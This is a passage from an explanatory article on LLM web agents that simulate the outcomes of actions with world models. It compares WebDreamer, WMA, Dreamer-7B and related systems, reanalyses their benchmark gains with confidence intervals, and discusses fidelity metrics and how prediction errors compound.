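| Scroll down | More kettles come into view | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.33 |

The agent sorts the list and can read the real prices at the next step. If the scorer had mistakenly given the second action four 1s instead of two, that action's average would have been 0.67, and the agent would have put the wrong kettle in the cart. The mistake would have been in the rating, since the prediction that the click would put a kettle in the cart was accurate.

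This example also shows a weakness in the scale. When the agent simulates only one step ahead, a useful step that doesn't finish the task should score 0.5, but an action that only appears to finish it can score 1. If the scorer is accurate, all useful intermediate steps tie at 0.5, so the agent can reject a bad action but has little basis for choosing the best of several good ones.

### WebDreamer's gains with GPT-4o

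Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with a reactive agent on three benchmarks. To save money, they used 100 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks, drawn at random within each level of difficulty. The number of tasks solved is in brackets:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reactive agent | WebDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 233 | 17.6% (41) | 23.6% (55) |
| Online-Mind2Web | 100 | 26% (26) | 37% (37) |
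| Mind2Web-Live | 104 | 20.2% (21) | 25.0% (26) |

Gu and colleagues describe these as relative gains of 34.1%, 42.3% and 23.8%. Those percentages are correct but make the differences sound larger than they are. For example, the 23.8% gain on Mind2Web-Live amounts to five more completed tasks.

With so few tasks, luck could account for a good part of any single result. If two agents with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ each attempt $n$ tasks, the standard error of the difference between them is

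$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the difference. On VisualWebArena, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the interval around the 6-point gain reaches from slightly below zero to 13.3. The other two benchmarks have fewer tasks and wider intervals:

| Benchmark | Gain, in points | 95% interval |
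|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 6.0 | −1.3 to 13.3 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 11.0 | −1.8 to 23.8 |
| Mind2Web-Live | 4.8 | −6.5 to 16.2 |
| All 437 tasks together | 6.9 | 1.3 to 12.5 |

The results rule out a gain of zero only when the benchmarks are pooled. Across all 437 tasks, the reactive agent solved 88 and WebDreamer solved 118. The paper's site-by-site results for VisualWebArena add up to 54 tasks for WebDreamer instead of 55, but using 54 moves the pooled interval only slightly, to between 1.0 and 12.2 percentage points. The gain is probably real, but it could be as small as one or two points or as large as twelve.

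This calculation treats the agents as if they had attempted different tasks, when in fact they attempted the same ones. A paired test would count the tasks that only WebDreamer solved, $b$, and the tasks that only the reactive agent solved, $c$, and compute

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

A $z$ above 1.96 excludes zero at the same 95% level. On VisualWebArena, $b - c$ is 14. If WebDreamer gained 20 tasks and lost 6, $z$ is 2.7, which is well above the threshold. If it gained 35 and lost 21, $z$ is 1.9, which falls just short. The published success rates would be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether the gain is significant.

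Some errors don't depend on the number of tasks. The automatic judge for Online-Mind2Web makes mistakes, and live websites change between runs. Gu and colleagues also compared horizons of one, two and three steps on the same 100 tasks, and the 37% may be slightly too high because it is the best of the three results.

On VisualWebArena, tree search with real interactions solved 61 tasks (26.2%), 8.6 points more than the reactive agent. The interval for that difference, 1.1 to 16.1 points, excludes zero, so this benchmark alone supports an advantage over the reactive agent. Tree search solved only six more tasks than WebDreamer, a difference well within sampling error.

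### Training a simulator on the sites themselves

WebDreamer relies on GPT-4o's existing knowledge of websites. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) doubted that such knowledge was enough, because the general-purpose models they tested often failed to recognise which page an action would lead to. For their WMA agent, they trained a world model on transitions from WebArena.

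WebArena has test tasks but no training tasks, so Chae and colleagues had a language model write 870 instructions for its sites. GPT-4o-mini attempted each one five times, while a program recorded every page, the action that followed and the next page. After removing duplicates, the researchers had about 14,000 of these transitions.

Chae and colleagues extracted the differences between a page before and after a click, instead of training a model to write out the whole next page. They represent pages as accessibility trees, which are text outlines of a page's elements and average about 4,000 tokens. Most of those tokens are the same before and after a click, so training a model to write whole pages would mostly teach it to copy.

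To find the differences, a program has to decide which element on the new page corresponds to which element on the old one. Let $C_{ij}$ be the cost of pairing old element $i$ with new element $j$, with a low cost for elements that look alike. The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the one-to-one pairing $\sigma$ with the lowest total cost:

$$\min_{\sigma} \sum_i C_{i,\sigma(i)}$$

Suppose the agent clicks "Add to Cart" on a kettle's page. These costs are invented for illustration:

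| Old element | New: "Cart (1)" | New: "Add to Cart" | New: "Kettle is in your cart" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cart (0)" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| "Add to Cart" | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |

The pairing with the lowest total mismatch, 0.1, matches the old cart counter with the new one and the old button with the new one, leaving the message without a partner. The program records the counter as updated and the message as added, and drops the unchanged button from the list. An old element without a partner would count as deleted. Minimising the total mismatch helps on a real results page with twenty nearly identical buttons, because a program that matched elements one at a time could give an early button the partner that belonged to a later one.

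A language model then turns the list into ordinary prose, something like "The cart now holds one item, and a message confirms that the kettle was added." This description, written $\tilde{o}_{t+1}$, is what the world model learns to predict. Chae and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, to give the description a high probability. The usual form of the training loss is

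$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log p(\tilde{o}_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t, I)$$

where $o_t$ is the current page, $a_t$ the action and $I$ the user's instruction. Including the instruction, which WebDreamer's world-model prompt leaves out, may help the model decide which changes are worth mentioning. But the training pages come from an agent that was pursuing the instruction, so the model could learn to predict pages that suit the user's goal even after an action that doesn't lead to them.

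At decision time, the policy samples several actions and the world model describes the outcome of each. The scorer, another trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B, estimates how far along the task would be after each action. It is trained to predict the step number divided by the total number of steps, so the third step of a successful six-step recording counts as 0.5 and the fifth as 0.83. Unlike WebDreamer's scale, this one can give different scores to two useful steps that bring the agent to different points in the task. The policy needs no further training.

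### WMA's results, site by site

On WebArena's 812 tasks, simulation raised the success rate from 12.8% to 16.6% with GPT-4o as the policy (about 31 more tasks) and from 9.4% to 13.5% with GPT-4o-mini (about 34 more). The same unpaired calculation gives intervals for the gain of roughly 0.4 to 7.3 points with GPT-4o and 1 to 7 points with GPT-4o-mini, so both intervals exclude zero without pooling.

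The gains varied a lot from site to site. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini:

| Site | Without simulation | WMA | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 18.8% | 19.3% | 0.5 |
| Reddit copy | 5.3% | 7.9% | 2.6 |
| Content management | 8.2% | 11.5% | 3.3 |
| GitLab (software projects) | 3.1% | 8.7% | 5.6 |
| Map | 11.6% | 22.3% | 10.7 |

Chae and colleagues suggest that simulation helped so little on the shopping site because the lists of products vary so much from one search to another, which makes the site's behaviour harder to learn. This would again be a problem of the hidden product database. The explanation is plausible, but Gu and colleagues found no such weakness in their own shopping tasks, where WebDreamer with GPT-4o raised the score from 22 to 30 out of 114.

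Other agents of the time did much better than the WMA agent. Chae and colleagues list two, both using GPT-4, that solved more than 35% of WebArena's tasks. SteP follows procedures that people wrote by hand, and Agent Workflow Memory reuses routines from earlier attempts. Those agents could take up to 30 actions per task and WMA only five, but the limit explains little of the gap, since plain chain of thought with GPT-4o solved only 13.1% of tasks with 30 actions. In 2024, good routines helped agents far more than a simulator did, though an agent could use both.

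Chae and colleagues tried the combination on Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks from 137 websites. They added their world model to Agent Workflow Memory, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the policy. A step counts as correct if the agent picks the right element and the right type of action, and a task succeeds only if every step is correct:

| Test tasks | Correct steps | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 62.8% → 67.0% | 15.3% → 25.4% |
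| New websites | 58.6% → 61.3% | 6.2% → 8.5% |
| New subject areas | 60.7% → 63.4% | 9.5% → 10.1% |

The single-step results partly support Chae and colleagues' claim of strong generalisation, with gains of about three points on websites and subjects outside the training set. But the gain in completed tasks falls from ten points to less than one as the tests move away from the world model's training data, which is a concern for an agent meant to work on any website.

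In another test, the policy proposed a single action, read the world model's predicted outcome and could then revise the action. On the map site, this *self-refinement* reached 13.4%, compared with 11.6% without simulation and 22.3% for the full propose–simulate–score loop. Most of the benefit there came from having several options to compare.

### A simulator for the whole web

Calling GPT-4o for every prediction is slow and expensive, and the WMA approach needs new training data for each group of sites. Gu and colleagues built Dreamer-7B as a small world model meant to work on websites in general.

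A program started from addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and moved from page to page at random. It was more likely to choose common actions such as clicking. It was also more likely to choose elements that had just appeared, such as a button that drops down when the pointer hovers over a menu, because these show how one action makes another possible. GPT-3.5-turbo supplied search terms that suited the page.

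The program took a screenshot before and after each action. Qwen2-VL-72B, an open model that accepts images, described the change between the two, with instructions to focus on what it means for a user and skip trivial details. Describing a change is much easier than predicting it because the model can see the result. A smaller model trained on the descriptions can therefore learn to predict outcomes that the larger model would get wrong from the first screenshot alone.

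After filtering out failed actions, blocked pages and harmful content, Gu and colleagues had 3.16 million transitions from 1.25 million web addresses. Clicks made up 84% of them. They left out scrolling, which had contributed little in early trials. The transitions came from many points in a walk, on average between the fourth and fifth action, so the data also included pages well beyond the home page. They used it to train Qwen2-VL-7B, a smaller version of the model that wrote the descriptions, on 64 Nvidia H100 chips.

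Putting different world models into the WebDreamer loop gives these success rates. GPT-4o still rates the outcomes in every WebDreamer row, and the last column adds up the tasks solved:

| World model | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live | Tasks solved, of 437 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reactive agent) | 17.6% | 26% | 20.2% | 88 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2% | 31% | 19.2% | 91 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 21.0% | 31% | 18.3% | 99 |
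| Dreamer-7B | 21.9% | 35% | 24.0% | 111 |
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37% | 25.0% | 118 |

Before training, the 7B model helped little as a simulator. The full loop with its predictions solved only three more tasks than no simulation. After training, it solved another 20 and surpassed a model ten times its size. Dreamer-7B did better than its untrained version on all three benchmarks, but the interval for the difference runs from −1.0 to 10.2 points, so these tests are too small to settle how much training on the 3.1 million examples helped.

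Dreamer-7B and GPT-4o also differ in what they predict. In one example, the action is a click on "Dosage" on a page about a medicine. GPT-4o correctly predicts the information that will appear, but adds details about the page's address and layout. Dreamer-7B describes only the information. Gu and colleagues think the extra details can distract the model that chooses between actions.

Gu and colleagues then continued training Dreamer-7B on each VisualWebArena site separately, with 25,000 more transitions per site, and removed searches that matched the test tasks. Solved tasks rose from 12 to 14 on the classifieds site and from 29 to 30 on the shop. They stayed at 10 on the Reddit copy, whose long pages of text may be hard for a small model to read. The total rose from 51 to 54, a gain that could easily be chance. GPT-4o also solved 54 in the paper's site-by-site figures, although the paper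 describes the specialised model as surpassing it. A specialised 7B model that matches GPT-4o is still useful because it costs less to run.

### Where web agents stand in late 2026

The reactive baselines in these experiments were weak, and so were most of the alternatives. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), which introduced Online-Mind2Web, found that most recent agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. Scores have since risen far beyond WebDreamer's 37%. In December 2026 the research institute Ai2 released MolmoWeb 2, a family of open web agents. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, scored 75.3% according to Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026), and the version with four billion parameters scored 60.3%. *HyWe* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 74.7%.

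Some published scores are higher, but they depend heavily on the judge and the software around the model. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a list of published scores that runs to April 2026, puts Browser Use Cloud first with 97%, as scored by a judge that Browser Use's own developers built. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 follows with 93%, while Microsoft measured 86.67% for the same model with different software. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.5% in one setup on Steel.dev's list and 65.8% in the comparison with MolmoWeb 2. Human and automatic judges can also score the same agent differently. The Navigator agent scored 78.7% with human judges and 64.7% with the benchmark's automatic judge. A ranking of the top systems would therefore mean little, but all of them score far higher than the 2024 agents.

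The original WebArena shows similar progress. Wizwand's *Web Task Automation on WebArena All tasks* lists cotomi Act first, with a May 2026 result of 75.7%. Chae and colleagues report that people solve about 78% of the tasks. Agents have more room to improve on a harder successor. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) reports 62.3% each for OpenAI's Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5. Its 300 tasks cover 20 web applications, and some depend on audio or video.

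The leading agents with published designs don't seem to owe their scores to a separate simulation step. *OpAgent* (2026), which led the WebArena leaderboard in January 2026 with 71.6%, divides the work between specialised roles and emphasises recovery from errors. Steel.dev lists four roles, none of which is a world model: a planner, a reflector, a summariser and a grounder, which locates elements on the page. The first MolmoWeb agents chose the next action directly from the instruction and a screenshot, and Le Fil IA attributes the improvement in version 2 to reinforcement learning on real websites, where a judge model rates each complete attempt. Codex and Claude Code are general coding agents, and neither needs a separate web simulator to work. Outsiders can't check whether closed products such as Browser Use Cloud use a simulation step.

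Better models account for much of the rise. On Princeton University's leaderboard, *SeeAct* reaches 42.33% on Online-Mind2Web with GPT-5, compared with 30.7% on Steel.dev's list for the same simple agent with GPT-4o. That difference is about as large as WebDreamer's gain on the same benchmark, and it needed no simulation step. Simulation might still help a newer model. A reasoning model may also consider what a click will do before it answers, which would be simulation without a separate prompt, but success rates don't measure how often that happens. Researchers are still testing explicit simulation. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) adapts WebDreamer's scoring prompt to desktop programs, for agents that have a tutorial to follow.

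## How accurate are the predictions, and how fast do errors build up?

A web agent's success rate doesn't measure how accurate its simulated pages are, because a good scorer can make up for a vague prediction, and the agent can fail even with perfect predictions if its candidate actions are poor. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) therefore separates fidelity from *utility*, the reward that an agent gains by using the world model.

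Researchers measure fidelity in several ways:

| Measure | What counts as a good prediction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match of the full state | Every detail equals the true next state | One harmless difference counts as a failure |
| Match of the change | The predicted changes equal the real ones | Trivial changes count as much as important ones |
| Choice between two pages | The model picks the true next page over a wrong one | Recognising a page is easier than predicting it |
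| Judged correctness or realism | A language model rates the prediction highly | The judge makes mistakes of its own |
| Behaviour consistency | The agent would act the same on the predicted state as on the real one | The result depends on the agent |

These measures can rank the same predictions in opposite orders. Suppose a user wants a blue shirt, and the real results page lists ten shirts. One prediction includes every shirt except the blue one. Another includes the blue shirt but leaves out four others. The first prediction is closer to the real text, but an agent that reads it can't find the right product.

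Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, use the term *metric inversion* for cases where a metric gives the worse state a higher score. They deleted either irrelevant content or the target object from a state and scored the results. A measure of word overlap gave 0.80 without the irrelevant content and 0.96 without the target. GPT-4o, judging the content, made the same mistake, with scores of 0.47 and 0.82.

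Their alternative uses a fixed reference agent, Qwen3-8B, and a record of what an agent did next in the real environment. Let $\bar\ell$ be the average log probability per token that the reference agent gives to that recorded action. The score compares this value on the predicted and real states:

$$\text{score} = \exp\left(-\left|\bar\ell_{\text{pred}} - \bar\ell_{\text{real}}\right|\right)$$

If the action has an average log probability of −0.2 on the real page and −2.5 on a page without the target product, the score is $e^{-2.3}$, or 0.10. A prediction also loses points if it makes the recorded action too obvious. In the deletion test, removing irrelevant content gave a score of 0.76 and removing the target gave 0.10, so the score ranked the two correctly.

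*MemWM* (2026) proposes a compromise called Structured State Fidelity, which compares lists of the facts that matter in a given benchmark and ignores differences in wording. Someone has to choose those facts, but the measure doesn't depend on how one particular agent behaves.

### GPT-4 in 31 text games

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of exact match. Their dataset, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, contains 76,369 transitions from 31 text games about everyday and elementary-science tasks. Each state is a structured list of objects and their properties, averaging about ten objects. They tested GPT-4, now several generations old, on 2,954 of these transitions.

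They separated the direct effects of an action from the changes that the environment makes by itself. If a player turns on a tap above a cup, the action changes the tap to "on", and the environment then fills the cup. These are GPT-4's best results across several versions of the prompt:

| What GPT-4 predicted | Correct when something changes | Correct when nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of the action | 77.1% | 90.2% |
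| Changes made by the environment | 49.7% | 93.8% |
| The whole transition | 59.9% | 73.9% |

Predictions were most accurate when the model was given written rules for each game. Without such rules, which web agents usually lack, GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 24.4% of the environment's own changes.

Most errors involved arithmetic, common sense or science, such as the temperature of water or the settings of a camera. When GPT-4 had to predict the whole transition at once, it also tended to leave out changes caused by the environment, including some that it predicted correctly when asked about them separately. On a sample from five games where GPT-4 did especially badly, four of the paper's authors averaged 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for GPT-4.

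Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *RLVR-World*, used the same dataset to train a much smaller model by reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of predictions for each state and action, and a program gives each prediction a reward $R_i$ by comparing it with the true next state. Training makes a prediction more likely if its reward is above the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

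If every prediction in a group is wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from comparing them. This was a problem for Wu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, which initially got only 0.08% of the changing transitions right. They first trained it on worked answers from DeepSeek-R1, which raised that figure to 24.2%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 33.8%.

Accuracy on unchanged states rose much more, from 38.9% to 83.7%. The small model's overall accuracy of 63.2% nearly equals the 64.8% that GPT-4 achieved when prompted to output only the differences. But GPT-4 correctly predicted 51.6% of the transitions that changed the state, far more than the small model did, and these transitions matter most for planning.

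Wu and colleagues repeated the training on web pages that Chae and colleagues had collected for the WMA agent. The reward was the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of predicted changes that are real) and recall (the share of real changes that the model predicted):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a click changes four elements and the model predicts five changes, three of them correctly, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. Reinforcement learning raised the average F1 from 49.9% to 65.1%. With DeepSeek-V3 as both policy and scorer, an agent using the world model improved its success rate on WebArena from 12.06% to 14.29%. That would be about 18 more successes on the full set of 812 tasks, which is within sampling error.

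### What 59.9% per step means over ten steps

Wang and colleagues tested each prediction from the true previous state, so their experiment doesn't measure how errors build up. They estimated it with a short calculation:

$$0.599^{10} \approx 0.006$$

If each of ten steps has a 59.9% chance of being right, all ten are right only 0.6% of the time. This calculation relies on assumptions that may make language models look like worse planners than they are.

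Let $p_k$ be the probability that prediction $k$ is right, given that all the earlier ones were. The chance that $n$ predictions in a row are right is then

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Setting every $p_k$ to 0.599 assumes that errors are independent and all steps are equally hard, but some games are much easier to predict than others. If the model were right 95% of the time in half the games and 24.8% of the time in the other half, the average would still be 59.9%. The chance of ten correct predictions in a row would then be about 30%, almost all of it from the easy games. For a given average, differences in difficulty between games always raise the chance of a perfect run. The 59.9% also applies only to transitions that change something, and a real sequence may include easier steps where nothing changes.

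The calculation also assumes that a plan needs every detail to be right, but a wrong stove temperature doesn't affect a plan for washing a cup. If the model predicts all the relevant details correctly 95% of the time at each step, it gets them right for ten steps in a row about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, this rises to about 90%. Ignoring irrelevant details doesn't help when the plan depends on something the model predicts poorly, as in the game about bathwater temperature.

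When an agent replans after every real observation, its prediction errors compound only within the planning horizon, so it doesn't need ten correct predictions in a row. But at 59.9% accuracy per step, the chance that every prediction is right is 36% for two steps and 21% for three, so even a short simulation would often contain a mistake.

### Completing whole tasks in a simulated world

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured both single-step accuracy and what happens over a whole task. Their environments include ALFWorld, the science experiments of SciWorld, the text adventures of TextWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. A fifth, StableToolBench, asks for the responses of software tools. The table gives exact match for a single step:

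| World model | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1% | 13.1% | 9.2% | 46.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1% | 49.4% | 44.3% | 65.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0% | 73.1% | 49.1% | 56.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on transitions | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% | 48.9% |

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these environments beat both larger models in all five. In a 2026 survey of text world models, Li and colleagues call this gap between prompted and trained models one of the field's most consistent findings. Part of the gap is probably due to prompted models not knowing how an environment phrases its replies. Three examples raised GPT-5's SciWorld score from 13.1% to 49.4%, most likely by showing it that phrasing, since three examples can't teach it much science.

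To test longer sequences, the researchers had an agent complete a task entirely inside the trained world model, then replayed its actions in the real environment. The *consistency ratio* is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it works directly in the real environment. The middle column below shows how often ten steps in a row would match exactly if errors were independent. Huang and colleagues report that tasks in WebShop and TextWorld average about ten steps.

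| Environment | One-step exact match | Ten exact matches in a row | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 99% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 87% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 3% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 10% | 0.67 |

The two right-hand columns measure different things, and in TextWorld and WebShop they differ so much that exact match is a poor guide to whether a plan will work. TextWorld can describe the same state in several ways, so many predictions that fail exact match there are harmless. WebShop has the lower ratio despite its higher exact match, because the trained model can't predict which products a search will return. When the simulation started from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

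The consistency ratio also has a weakness: it compares how many tasks are solved directly and by replay, without checking whether they are the same tasks. Huang and colleagues showed this by checking individual tasks. With the same kind of world model, the agent Qwen3-8B solved 29 of 200 WebShop tasks directly and 24 by replay, a ratio of 0.83, but only 10 tasks were solved both ways. The *pairwise* ratio, which is the share of directly solved tasks that also succeed by replay, was therefore 0.34. It was higher for stronger agents, at 0.76 for GPT-4o and 0.73 for GPT-5.

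Huang and colleagues then trained the world model further, using their behaviour score as the reward. Exact match in WebShop rose only from 79.05% to 79.19%, but the pairwise ratio rose to 0.48 for Qwen3-8B and 0.84 for GPT-4o, though only to 0.74 for GPT-5. They trained each version once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. In lookahead planning, Qwen3-8B solved three more tasks out of 200 with the improved world model than with the original, and GPT-4o solved one more.

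A trained world model is also less reliable for agents that behave differently from the one that supplied its training data. *From Word to World* used GPT-4o to collect the data. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, a world model trained on 4,000 GPT-4o attempts had a consistency ratio of only 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Training on a mix of agents helped with unfamiliar agents on average, but not with every agent. Using 1,000 attempts from each of four agents instead, none of them GPT-4o-mini, raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio to 0.81. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.87 to 0.75, even though it was one of the four.

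The same world model can check a single risky action. In WebShop, buying a product ends the task, so the agent first simulated the purchase and went ahead only if the world model predicted success. With up to two checks per task, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%. With up to fifty checks, it was only 25.6%, perhaps because repeated checks fill the agent's context with material unlike a normal task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained less, from 61% to 65% with up to four checks. The world model also predicted whether the task had succeeded, so it acted partly as a scorer.

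### Recognising the next web page

Chae and colleagues ran a simpler test before they built the WMA agent. They gave a model a page from WebArena and an action, and asked it to choose between two possible next pages. Both pages came from the same browsing session, and the incorrect one was selected because its wording was similar to the correct one's. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 54.75%, which is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance because the test had only 100 instructions. They concluded that these models had no world model of websites.

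A later test in *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contradicts this. It followed the same design with 100 other cases from WebArena, leaving out steps near the start and end of each session. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B scored 77%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 86%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been close to chance in the first test, so the result must depend heavily on the prompt, the model version or the choice of cases. The claim that such models lack any world model was too strong.

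Mei and colleagues also asked the models to write a complete plan for a task. A judge model compared each plan with a tutorial, and only 50% to 65% agreed with it. The models were better at recognising the result of one action than at writing a whole procedure.

Chae and colleagues' error analysis shows what goes wrong when a model has to write the prediction itself. A computer science graduate or student went through 50 wrong predictions from their trained world model:

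- 42% included things that should not have been there, such as products that the shop doesn't sell.
- 26% misunderstood how a page element works. For example, the model expected a search to succeed although the agent had left old text in the search box.
- 24% were correct but too generic, such as a promise of "various order-related functionalities".
- The remaining 8% had other faults, such as skipping a page and describing a later one.

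The sample contains only errors, so we can't use it to estimate how often the world model is wrong. The types of error also affect planning differently. An invented product can lead the agent to the wrong page, while a generic description gives the scorer little basis for ranking one action above another.

### Judged correctness and realism

Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, tested newer models on WebWorld-Bench, which they built alongside a web simulator of their own. GPT-4o judges whether a predicted page correctly shows the effect of an action. In a separate test, it sees the predicted page beside the real one and picks the more realistic. A realism score of 50% means that the judge can't tell them apart. The last two columns cover the part of the benchmark where the model describes the change in words, as the world models in WebDreamer and WMA do:

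| Model | Correctness, average | Realism, average | Correctness, in words | Realism, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.5% | 35.4% | 34.2% | 62.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 36.2% | 31.4% | 61.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 71.3% | 47.4% | 29.4% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.3% | 43.2% | 35.4% | 49.5% |

For three of the four models, when the model described changes in words, the judge usually rated its description as more realistic than the reference but gave it only about a third of the marks for correctness. A scorer could easily accept a realistic but incorrect description. The low correctness scores may partly reflect how the judge compares short descriptions, but they are still a reason not to use realism as a measure of accuracy.

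The scores also depend on the judge. With Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge, GPT-4o's average correctness fell from 59.5% to 51.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's rose to 72.8%, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

In the long-horizon consistency part of WebWorld-Bench, the model receives the real history of a session with more than ten steps and predicts what comes next. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 82.9%, above its own average. This shows that the model can use a long history, but not that it could simulate ten steps from its own predictions.

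*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) extends evaluation by a judge beyond websites. The judge compares each prediction with the real observation on five criteria, and the benchmark covers seven domains, including terminals, software engineering and Android phones. The paper reports that the Qwen team's trained world model significantly outperforms the frontier models they tested.

### Errors that make every plan look good

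WebDreamer still beat the reactive agent when it planned two or three steps ahead, but it did worse than when it planned only one. Gu and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-4o's tendency to propose simulated actions that sounded useful for the task, even when the predicted page didn't offer them.

Suppose a user wants the cheapest flight to Rome, and the agent compares clicking "Flights" with clicking "Hotels". After one simulated step, the two predicted pages are clearly different. At the second step, GPT-4o might propose "sort flights by price" in both cases, although the hotel page has no such option. Both simulations then end with a list of cheap flights, so their scores no longer separate the good click from the bad one.

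These errors mostly make bad actions look good, so averaging over more simulations doesn't remove them the way it would remove random errors. Xiao and colleagues describe a similar bias in their own simulator, which tends to predict outcomes that are too favourable to the agent's action.

Huang and colleagues tested this in TextWorld with a very small agent, Qwen3-0.6B. The agent failed all 200 tasks in the real environment but solved 85 of them inside a world model trained on real transitions. After the world model received the additional training with the behaviour score, the agent solved only 19. A simulator that is too easy also makes weak agents look much better than they are when it is used for testing.

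### Giving the model something to look up

Giving the world model information about the software it is simulating can reduce errors. R-WoM (Mei and colleagues) searches a collection of tutorials for those relevant to the user's task. A language model rewrites the search query and reorders the results, and the world model reads the best matches before it simulates each action. It writes several future steps in one long piece of reasoning and ranks the simulated futures against each other.

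They tested this on tasks that had tutorials available: 87 from OSWorld, a benchmark for desktop software, and 113 from WebArena. These are the average success rates over three runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Method | OSWorld subset | WebArena subset |
|---|---|---|
| No simulation, no tutorials | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Tutorials only | 27.8% | 32.8% |
| WebDreamer | 31.2% | 31.9% |
| R-WoM | 38.5% | 34.6% |

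On OSWorld, R-WoM completed about six more tasks than WebDreamer, the next best method, a relative gain of 23.4%. On WebArena, its gain over tutorials alone was 5.6%, or two tasks. R-WoM also changes how the agent scores its options, so better predictions may not explain the whole improvement.

Tutorials made longer simulations more useful. WebDreamer's results got worse beyond two steps, while R-WoM, which uses tutorials, improved up to about three. Tutorials also raised the share of correct complete plans from 50–65% to 85–95%, though this test favored them because the judge also used tutorials as its standard.

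For tasks that had no tutorials, Mei and colleagues generated about 1,300 tutorials from recordings of other tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this version of R-WoM solved 49.3% of the remaining OSWorld tasks they tested, compared with 46.4% for WebDreamer and 45.8% for the agent without simulation. The gain was smaller than with the original tutorials, but this test used a stronger model.

An agent can also learn from its own actions. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe WorldEvolver, which stores each real transition as it happens. Before predicting the result of a new action, it retrieves the five past transitions whose actions are most similar to the new one. Similarity is the number of words two actions share divided by the number of distinct words across both. For example, "open fridge 1" and "open fridge 2" share two of four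 distinct words, so their similarity is 0.5.

WorldEvolver also compares each prediction with what actually happened. If they differ, a language model writes a general rule to prevent the mistake, and later observations raise or lower the rule's score. The program drops a rule from the prompt when its score falls to zero. None of this requires further training of the model. The figures below are exact match with Gemma-4-26B, an open model from Google:

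| Memory | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Learned rules only | 7.5% | 2.7% |
| Past transitions only | 47.2% | 34.7% |
| Both | 52.9% | 51.6% |

Past transitions account for most of the gain. They contain facts about the environment but also show the exact wording of its replies, so the starting score of 3.6% probably understates how much Gemma had already learned about households. Word overlap with the true observation, a less strict measure, rose from 35% to 77% in ALFWorld.

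To limit the harm from bad predictions, WorldEvolver shows the agent a prediction only when the world model gave its words a high enough average probability. With this filter, Gemma's success rate rose by 1.5 to 7.8 percentage points in all four combinations of environment and agent design. With the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, the rate rose in two combinations and fell in two, and none of these differences was larger than sampling error could explain.

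Zhang and colleagues also erased Gemma's memory between tasks. In ScienceWorld, exact match fell from 51.6% to 20.7%, but the success rate, measured without the filter, fell by only 1.1 points. The agent kept its memory across five attempts at each task, which reduced the effect. The agent can also recover from some wrong predictions once it sees the real outcome.

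## Does the gain come from predicting the outcome correctly?

Self-simulation gives the scorer no new evidence about the website, because the model writes each prediction from a history and an action that the scorer can use too. With $s$ for the hidden state, $h$ for the history, $a$ for the action and $\hat{o}$ for the simulated observation,

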